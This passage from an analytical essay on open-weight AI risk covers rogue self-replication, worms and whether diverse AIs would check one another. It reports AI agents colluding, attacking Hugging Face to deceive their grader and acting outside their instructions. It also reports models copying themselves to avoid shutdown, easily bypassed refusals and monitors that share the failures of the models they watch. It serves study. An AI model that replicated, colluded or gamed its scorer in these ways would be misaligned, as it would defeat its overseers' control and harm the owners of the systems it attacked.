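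Despite this, Amodei did not ask for a ban on open weights. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and hoped China would cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

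Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, above all China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He wrote that this danger did not depend on whether anyone published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret for the army. He proposed restricting exports of advanced chips and stopping large-scale distillation. Anthropic would gain from both measures, but he is right about secrecy, because a government that trains a model in secret can use it without giving its opponents a copy.

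In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on July 28, Zuckerberg (2026) argued for a balance of power. According to Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, however, he exempted biological threats from that argument. Platformer reported that his longer essay for Meta in August proposed adjusting safeguards if AI made new biological attacks possible, but objected that he never explained what to do about a harm that people could not correct afterward, such as an engineered pandemic.

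Zuckerberg's plan to give police and armed forces more compute than criminals is a stronger defense for software than for biology. A government with a thousand times as much compute as a criminal can search its own software for flaws much more thoroughly, even with the same model. It could also design a vaccine sooner, but the extra compute would not shorten the weeks people need to develop immunity and would do little to speed up factory construction.

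Physical controls could help more, because they slow attacks rather than speeding up defense. Companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies can monitor for new pathogens to notice outbreaks earlier. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends both, along with factories in many places that could produce treatments in an emergency. It still rates the present balance in biology as strongly favoring offense, though it calls its ratings speculative.

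The effect of these controls depends on what an attacker still needs after getting advice from a model. If the attacker must order DNA from a few known companies and learn difficult laboratory skills, controls on suppliers could prevent most attempts. If Amodei is right that ordinary materials may be enough, the controls will miss many attackers. Either way, publishing a model that can design such weapons adds attackers, and it gives defenders little that they wouldn't get if vaccine researchers had early access to the model.

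The third premise is therefore easier to defend if developers remove dangerous biological skills before publishing a model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising way to make open weights safer. A published model that could repair software but could not help make a virus would keep much of its value for cyber defense. But developers would have to show that users could not restore the missing skills by fine-tuning.

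### Stability among billions of holders

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that balance would work even outside biology. In an Open Forum article, he compares Zuckerberg's proposal with the claim that a good person with a gun stops a bad one. Cold War strategists built careers on working out how two nuclear powers could avoid destroying each other, and Wroe sees no reason to assume that 8.3 billion people with access to superintelligence would reach stability more easily.

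Large numbers help attackers if a single success is enough. If one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe and had the means to try, that would be about 8,300 people worldwide. If each tried once and defenders stopped 99.9 percent of the attempts, about eight would still succeed. Altman is right that most people are good, but that does not help much here, because the good majority would have to stop every attempt.

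Wroe's nuclear comparison is less convincing for software. The nuclear powers relied on threats of retaliation because they had no good defense against a large missile attack, whereas a software company that repairs a flaw can protect all its users at once. Defenders' efforts add up in this case, which is why Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in repairing a system as a single defender. Honest users' greater numbers can be an advantage, provided they report the flaws they find and others install the repairs.

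Wroe also worries that, even if everyone eventually had good defenses, a wave of cyberattacks might come first and be serious enough to prevent the future that Zuckerberg promises. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives this fear some support, because in it the number of zero-days rises before it falls. The danger is greatest when AI models are good enough to find many flaws but defenders have not yet repaired most of them.

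Wroe proposes cautious release under regulation by elected governments, so that defenders can keep pace with attackers at each step. For ordinary cybercrime, this is a better plan than giving everyone the strongest model at once, because defenders could use the model to repair important software before attackers had it. The plan works less well against a government that abuses its power, since the same government would decide who counted as a defender. People who fear such abuse would want some capable models to be outside the government's control already, even if that meant more crime.

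## Does release multiply uncontrolled AI agents?

People who download a model may lose control of it or may not want to control it. Publishing weights could therefore add rogue agents as well as human attackers. This bears on the fifth premise, that uncontrolled copies add less danger than publication removes. By late 2026, researchers had seen open-weight models break into test servers and install working copies of themselves there. Experts expected the first self-sustaining copies outside the laboratory to appear later.

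### How agents escape control

An operator might set an agent loose on purpose, for example to commit fraud without leaving a person for the police to arrest. Someone else might start an agent on a rented server, give it money and a vague goal, and lose track of it. An agent might also obtain hardware by itself and start more copies of itself there, so switching off the original machine does not stop it. These cases can overlap, since a criminal may start an agent that spreads further than intended.

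Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for agents to spread and harder for the developer to control them. An agent that runs on a closed model can't copy itself without stealing the company's guarded weights, whereas anyone can download published weights. The developer can't monitor agents that run on downloaded copies, cut them off or repair their faults. Users can remove a published model's refusals and, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, switch off any additional programs that screen its answers.

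Developers of closed models also lose control of agents, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic traced four incidents to cybersecurity tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do the same for copies that other people run, because it doesn't have their transcripts.

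*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that loss of control in open models is at least as dangerous as loss of control inside the leading laboratories, and much harder to prevent. The claim about danger is doubtful as long as the laboratories have better models and far more compute. The claim about prevention is more convincing, because no single organization can find every copy of an open model or turn them all off.

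### METR's account of rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how uncontrolled AI agents might multiply. According to the Longterm Wiki, METR had earlier introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability involved.

In METR's scenario, the weights of a capable model leave the developer's control through publication or theft. An agent running on them then earns money, perhaps from online scams, and buys hardware, perhaps through a shell company. It runs more copies of itself on this hardware, and they earn more money. The agents also hide their machines in many places so that the authorities can't stop them all at once. METR thought the population might grow until it could do the work of millions of people. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*,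 METR concluded that shutting down the hidden clusters would probably be impractical.

The population of agents grows only while the average copy earns more than its hardware costs. Suppose a copy needs one data-center chip, rented at $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day. If it earns $50 a day, it can save up to rent a second chip, but if it earns $20, it soon can't pay for the one it has. Earnings may fall as the agents multiply, because they compete for the same victims and banks learn to recognize the scams. Agents that steal compute avoid the hardware cost, but they depend on the machines' owners not noticing.

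### What RepliBench measured

The UK's AI Security Institute developed a test of the skills this would take. UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into four abilities:

- obtaining a model's weights
- obtaining money or compute
- installing copies on new machines
- keeping them running without people regaining control

The researchers tested each ability separately, using simulated versions of services such as cloud companies. In one task the agent had to open a cloud account, and in another it had to fool an identity check with a fabricated ID card and a matching selfie. In a harder task, it had to install copies of itself across a network, and those copies had to be able to make further copies.

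The best of the seven leading models tested had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An agent that fails to open an account may be able to try again, but a failed theft could alert the owner.

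No model passed the identity check. The models also had trouble getting past realistic protections on weights and setting up durable copies. An open-weight model does not have to get past those protections, and a human accomplice could open the account that requires the identity check. For an open-weight model with an accomplice, the main remaining difficulty was keeping its copies running.

On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Both models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing copies and keeping them running. A real agent would also have to complete all four stages without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance of passing each stage, independent of the others, it would complete all four 13 percent of the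 time. Published weights make the first stage unnecessary, which would raise the chance of completing the rest to 22 percent.

These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and UK AISI notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or would try to. When the report was published, UK AISI had seen no model attempt this spontaneously. However, Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

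### Open-weight models that copied themselves

RepliBench tests the stages separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) combines a break-in and the copying that follows it in a single test. The agent had to find a flaw in a website, obtain the login details for the server behind it, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

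| Model running the agent | Weights | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The table leaves out runs where the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, but the researchers found the refusals inconsistent and easy to get around.

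The Qwen models copied their own weights. The closed models could not access theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. In some runs the agent downloaded it from Hugging Face without the researchers suggesting it. A rogue agent running on a closed model could therefore use published weights to set up helpers that the model's developer cannot switch off. The helpers would be weaker than the agent that installed them and might not share its goals.

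The copies could also replicate themselves. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India. They then ended the experiment, although the last copy was able to continue.

These servers were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no further defenses, and login details that the website exposed. The agent also knew the target's address. Outside the test, it would have to find vulnerable servers with a suitable chip, which Air and colleagues consider the most likely bottleneck.

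If one attempt in three succeeds, each copy has to find more than three suitable servers, on average, before somebody removes it for the population to grow. Time is less of an obstacle, because a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and the paper cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

A worm, which is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine, could ease the shortage of suitable servers by letting its copies share them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each machine. Infected machines with powerful chips can run the model for copies of the worm on machines without them. Each infection therefore costs the attacker nothing, and no AI provider can stop the worm by refusing its requests.

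The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. Fortune (2026) reports that on average it broke into nearly three quarters of them and established itself on nearly two thirds. It could also read newly published security warnings and exploit flaws that the model had not encountered in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy. Ordinary measures such as patching flaws, canceling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines would still block the ways it spreads.

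Household devices could ease the shortage further, because there are so many of them. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether AI could spread without data centers. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, describes how the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 connected television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, enough to write many fraudulent emails but too slow to compete with a data center.

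In another experiment, GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model across eight simulated devices in four of five trials and reached seven in the other. The smaller model did not spread by itself. Anthropic estimated from the recent rate of progress that small models might be able to spread by themselves by the end of 2026.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies computer worms, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the break-ins in the study were trivial. He also objected to the word "self-replicating", because the system divides a model among several devices instead of putting a complete copy on each. He expects AI to change the economics of attack and defense more than the kinds of attack. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have expected serious danger around the summer of 2027, somewhat later than Anthropic did.

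Bailey's objection to the word matters less if people are trying to remove the system. 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026) quotes the study's warning that such a system would have no central point from which to switch it off. That would be true whether each device held a whole model or a fifteenth of one.

### The nearest case outside a test

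In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec used a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service to catch a malicious agent, which it called "Skynet". The agent looks for exposed AI services and runs on them at their owners' expense. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

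TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec saw signs of a design "meant to sustain itself", in which each break-in could fund the next. This resembles METR's scenario, except that the agent uses other people's models and does not copy weights. The honeypot never ran the attackers' tools, and Symantec did not say how many real victims there were. Skynet is good evidence that criminals want agents that work without supervision, but it doesn't show that such an agent can keep itself running for long.

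Some of the services the agent looks for run commercial models, so criminals would build such agents even if nobody published weights. A commercial provider can close a hijacked account once it notices the abuse. If the agent has hijacked a model on a private server, only the server's owner can cut off its access.

### One careless operator among many

A small chance that any one operator releases a harmful agent becomes a large one if there are many operators. Let p be the chance for each operator and n the number of operators. If they act independently, the chance of at least one release is

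1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an invented value of 0.1 percent for p.

| Operators | Chance of at least one release | Average number of releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

For 10,000 operators to have less than a 1 percent chance of producing even one uncontrolled agent, each operator's chance would have to be below about one in a million. Screening could achieve roughly that for a few dozen laboratories, but not for everyone who can download the weights.

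However, the operators may not be independent. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault that makes every copy go rogue. With 10,000 operators, the average number of rogue agents is still ten, but there is a 99.9 percent chance of none and a 0.1 percent chance of 10,000 at once. Ten scattered agents would be a problem for the police, while 10,000 with the same goal would be closer to an attempted takeover. But publishing the weights also lets outsiders examine them, which makes it more likely that someone finds the fault beforehand.

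### Why many agents may have little power

A takeover depends on how much compute and skill a coordinated group has relative to everyone opposing it. Google has an estimated quarter of the world's AI compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents, so the total is about 20 million. If ten rogue agents each seized 1,000 H100 chips, far more than in any experiment so far, together they would have about 0.05 percent of that total. To match a laboratory with 10 percent of the world's compute, they would need 2 million chips, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

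Uncontrolled agents from different operators might not work together, because they would have different instructions and might compete for the same vulnerable servers. Copies of one model would cooperate more easily, particularly if they had the same unintended goal.

A small number of agents is a concern mainly because it could grow. If the agents doubled their 10,000 chips every month, they would have 2 million in less than eight months. But they would then be taking a tenth of the world's AI compute from owners who pay for it and would notice it was missing, so stealth would protect them much less than when they were few.

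A few agents could still do terrible harm without much compute, for instance by helping someone make a virus. That would add to the expected harm c in the earlier inequality, but it would not give the agents control of the world. Most of the additional danger from rogue copies is probably of this kind while much stronger systems remain under human control.

### Alexander's six months

In his August essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander relies on those stronger systems to give about six months' warning of a dangerous open model. He expects defense to have the advantage even after that.

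The argument depends on the closed models being aligned, and Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the closed models are misaligned too, they may give no warning, or a false one. He replies that the companies would then not have the danger under control anyway, so open-weight hobbyists would not be ruining a safe situation. This limits the blame that open models deserve, but it also means the six months protect people only if the companies learn to align their models.

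Defenders also have to act on a warning. They would have what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious users can exploit it. During that time, software companies could repair flaws and cloud companies could check for stolen accounts. For household devices, Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers of an infection and restrict their connection to a short list of safe sites. A British law already bans easily guessed default passwords. But people rarely replace their televisions and cameras within six months, so many vulnerable devices would still be in use.

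Alexander's view of politics makes the response less certain. He thinks societies hate to prepare for threats. He is content to wait for the first disaster caused by crime, which he expects to be limited, but he makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. A warning from an aligned closed model would come before any disaster, and it would help only if governments believed it. The closed model would need evidence that people could check for themselves, such as a demonstration that a published model deceives its users.

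### Why a short lag helps and harms

A short lag between the leader's model and published models makes the published models a better check on the leader. It also makes them more dangerous if they are misaligned, because the systems that could contain them are only slightly better. The table shows both effects, using the formula from the discussion of self-improvement and assuming that work per chip doubles every month. The middle column gives the share of effective capacity held by a hostile leader with 10 percent of the world's compute when everyone else uses the published model. In the last column, rogue agents have 10 percent of the compute and use the published model, while everyone else uses the leader's.

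| Lag | Hostile leader's share | Rogue agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 month | 18% | 5% |
| 4 months | 64% | 0.7% |

Lengthening the lag from one month to four makes the hostile leader much stronger and the rogue agents much weaker. The table assumes that rogue agents have ten percent of the world's compute, which is very high, so it overstates their absolute danger. It also assumes that the leader shares its model with every defender. If the leader reserves the model for a few customers, the other defenders have no advantage in quality over the rogue agents.

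The best lag therefore depends on which threat someone fears most and how fast AI improves. Someone who mainly fears the leading companies should want a short lag, and someone who mainly fears misaligned copies should want a long one. At a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag raises a hostile leader's share only to 18 percent, so defenders could have those months to prepare while the leader gains much less.

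If developers can make published models less able to act on their own while keeping them useful for defense, they don't need to trade the risk of uncontrolled agents against the risk of takeover by one system. Several developers have tried related methods, mostly to prevent misuse.

### Making a model safer before publication

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Testing what determined users could make of the model is sensible because nobody can reverse the release. But OpenAI's tests did not cover whether the model could survive and copy itself without an operator.

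Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI said that it filtered harmful material for gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without text relevant to biological threats and found that the missing knowledge was hard to restore by further training. The models could still use such information when given it in a prompt, so filtering protects less well against a user or agent that can search for the missing facts.

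Filtering produces one fixed model, whereas *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to produce several versions from one training run. The method, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, adds a small module to the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on text about viruses, for example, most of the learning goes into the virology module. The developer can then delete that module from the published version and keep it in the version for a trusted laboratory.

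The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting a module worked almost as well as never training on the subject, and further training on harmful data recovered little of the missing knowledge. One training run produced 16 possible versions of the model, one for each combination of modules. The method also worked on models with up to 5 billion parameters, but Muse Spark Open is more than 160 times that size.

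Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. It warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

Autonomy may well be one of them. Without the cybersecurity module, a model would probably be worse at breaking into servers. But the other steps in replication, such as renting a server, moving large files and starting a program, are part of ordinary software work, and a model that could not do them would be much less useful to businesses and defenders. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan's group in which an older open-weight model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. An operator who wanted to release an agent could provide that access.

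Removing knowledge also doesn't change a model's goals, so a model with no knowledge of virology could still pursue something its developers never intended. Training can make such behavior less common, but users can undo this with more training. Canal told Engadget that developers have many ideas for safeguards to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm, "but there's nothing robust so far".

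Until they do, testing for autonomy is mainly useful for deciding whether to publish at all. The mandatory tests Amodei proposes in the Anthropic statement cover alignment as well as cyber and biological risks. A test of autonomy would need a wide safety margin, because people keep improving the software around a model after its release. AISI found that the best such software in late 2024 raised success on a programming test by almost 40 percent over a basic version.

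Recent company policies have moved the other way. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it as a checkpoint in 2026. OpenAI reclassified it as a research subject, so it no longer holds up a release. METR also gave lower priority to a specific threshold for rogue replication, preferring to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt. This lower priority is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw the model if replication later proves easier than expected. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw them, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release.

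## Would many AI systems check one another?

The fourth premise of the hedge is that AI systems run by many people would check one another. Whether they would depends on how different the systems are as well as how many there are. Thousands of people may be running copies of a popular published model, but those copies share its weaknesses and any hidden goal.

### Copies and independent systems

Suppose each model has a 20 percent chance of having a blind spot for a certain kind of attack. If people defend themselves with five models whose blind spots are unrelated, the chance that all five miss the attack is 0.03 percent (0.2⁵). If they use copies of one model, the chance is 20 percent no matter how many copies they use.

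Real models fall between these extremes. When people average the answers of several systems, a standard formula gives the number of independent systems that would be equally reliable:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of systems and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that the systems are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation.

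| Correlation of errors | Three systems are worth | A thousand systems are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which were made by three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, so a few people with different opinions may be a better check on a forecast than any number of similar AIs.

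### What a check requires

For one system to stop another's bid for power, four things have to be true:

- It does not share the goals or failures that led to the bid.
- It, or its owner, notices the bid in time.
- It, or its owner, has a reason to oppose the bid.
- It has enough compute and skill to succeed.

How different the systems must be depends on who is attempting the takeover. If a company's executives are using an obedient AI, the goals come from the executives, so other people's copies of the same model would work against them, much as two armies can fight with the same rifle. The copies would still have the same blind spots, and a hidden instruction to obey the developer would make all of them useless as a defense. If the AI itself is misaligned, copies of it offer no protection.

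Holders of capable models may also prefer to let others take the risk of opposing a takeover. Suppose there are 1,000 holders, each of whom would lose 100 units in a takeover and 10 units by opposing it. Each holder who joins the opposition raises its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces that holder's own expected loss by only 0.1 units. A selfish holder would therefore stay out, even though all 1,000 acting together would stop the takeover and each would lose 10 units instead of 100.

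*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favor of a world with many AI systems, suggests that personal AIs could help with such problems by finding people with compatible interests, negotiating terms and making promises easier to enforce. If the assistants were at least partly open source, each party could test in advance whether the others would keep an agreement. Published weights would make such tests easier, although an owner could replace the model or its instructions afterward.

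### How often models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

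Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

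Accurate models give the same answer to most questions simply because they are both right, so researchers have to subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. If two unrelated models are each right 90 percent of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91 percent, they have half of the possible extra agreement:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

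In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to distinguish different wrong answers and account for the probability a model gives each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct more often than those of a more accurate Llama model. An AI that watches another for signs of a power grab may likewise accept reasoning that resembles its own. However, the researchers measured similarity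 with multiple-choice questions, and they did not establish that it caused the higher marks.

Comparing models in pairs can also miss the failure that matters most for the hedge, every available system failing at once. In the table, two invented groups of three models answer four questions.

| Question | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
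| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model fails on half the questions, and each pair of models fails together on one question in four. But only the first group has a question that every model fails.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. This would almost never have happened if their errors had been unrelated. Even a statistical model based on the measured correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail only about 2 percent. Chen concludes that adding more models helps little unless they fail on different questions. Seventeen problems is a small sample, though, and an error in a problem's official answer would make every model appear to fail it.

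Other results suggest more independence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored several models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations, compared with an average of 0.90 within a cluster of other models. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Two companies' models can therefore be almost uncorrelated on one kind of task and strongly correlated on another. Claude and Gemini are both closed, so if they are unusually independent, the benefit goes to people with access to both companies' services.

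*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) criticizes the claim that models give nearly interchangeable answers to open-ended requests. Earlier researchers had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, so much of the similarity they found came from the shared request. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, but different prompts reliably made the answers more varied.

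A defender could use different prompts to make copies of one published model approach a problem in different ways. That might uncover a flaw that the model can detect but usually misses. Prompting would not help with a flaw the model cannot detect, and it can't be expected to remove a hidden goal.

All these experiments measure answers to questions. Whether two models make the same mistakes in mathematics does not establish whether they have the same goals, including unintended ones. Zuckerberg's call for several laboratories whose models have different values addresses goals more directly, but training could still fail in the same way for models with different stated values.

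### Traits that pass from one model to another

Distillation could reduce the number of independent systems without anyone noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose the teacher's more often than it had before the training. They reported that misalignment could pass to a student in the same way.

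Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Teaching a model to love owls changes its weights, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights changes in a similar way when it learns to imitate those numbers, so it acquires the preference too. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers need not correspond to a love of owls. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

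If that condition holds, a rival built from scratch has some protection that modified versions of one published model lack. A company might carefully filter text written by another version, fine-tune its own copy on that text, and still give the copy a trait the company had never seen.

Researchers have since disagreed about how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether preferences for three animals transfer between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. The preferences did not transfer in either direction. For example, Qwen chose tigers 8.4 percent of the time before training on the OLMo teacher's numbers and 2.6 percent afterwards.

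*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between different models, including ones of different sizes and architectures, but it was usually weak with number lists. In the main set of small models, 97 percent of students from the same model as their teacher developed a stronger preference than any untreated student, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. That fell to 19 percent, with a typical gain of 0.8 points, when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

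The difference largely disappeared when students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the main comparison, students built from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of the animals' names, which filtering the text does not remove. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from a published model, but the developer of a closed model can withhold them. Open release may therefore make it easier for a trait to spread to models that others built from scratch.

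Subliminal transfer is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. In one experiment, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training and in 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

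Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that subliminal learning was typically absent when they trained all the weights, but it reappeared when they added penalties that limited how far training could change the student. Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA or such penalties, but in a very small model. Complex ideas are harder to transmit. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompting the teacher, the usual method, transferred a simple bias in only one of four models and failed for the phrase "AI is superior to humans".

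This is weak evidence that a Chinese laboratory would import an American model's secret plan by distilling its answers. The more likely problem is a flaw in one popular published model that its many copies and modified versions inherit.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company's staff later investigated with a published model, was also an accidental test of whether AI agents restrain one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate were communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the attack's height, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board took part.

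About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents hoped that breaking into Hugging Face would help them deceive the program scoring their work. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some gave up their own chance of a good score to get information for the group.

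Many agents were working on separate tasks, but they mostly reinforced one another's misconduct. Agents running on Sol joined in too, so a second model from the same developer was not an effective check. It is hard to say how much their common origin mattered. They were all trying to deceive the same scoring program, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Agents from competing companies might have done the same given the same incentives.

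The investigation itself lacked independence. There was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on Sol to analyze it. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose records it was reading. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. A capable model from another developer, whether closed or published, would have provided a useful second opinion.

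### Could diverse systems be kept from colluding?

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can use very capable AI systems without trusting any of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI as a collection of services, each performing a limited task with limited resources and time. Together they could do almost anything, including AI research, without any one system acting as a general agent with plans of its own.

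Drexler returned to the problem in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), which suggests dividing work among AI systems. One system might propose a plan while others look for errors, estimate risks and test parts of it. People would choose systems with different training and knowledge, give them competing tasks, and limit their memories and communication. To deceive people, the systems would have to agree on what to do without a safe way to discuss it, and a single critic could expose them.

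If ten critics each have a 30 percent chance of reporting a dangerous plan, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 3 percent (0.7¹⁰). If they are copies that always respond alike, the chance is 70 percent. Drexler's argument therefore depends on independence, which the studies of shared errors call into question. But the independence need not be complete, because one critic that notices the problem is enough.

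The OpenAI agents worked under almost the opposite of Drexler's conditions. They had similar origins and a common goal, and they found a way to exchange messages over several days. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, so their conduct shows that Drexler's conditions may be hard to maintain, though it does not refute his argument.

The opposing view is that sufficiently capable systems would bargain with each other at human expense. Suppose two AIs could fight for control of resources worth 100 units, each with an even chance of winning, and fighting would destroy 40 of them. Each can expect 30 units from a fight and 50 from an equal division. If each would get only 10 by continuing to serve people, both prefer the division, and their rivalry does not protect people.

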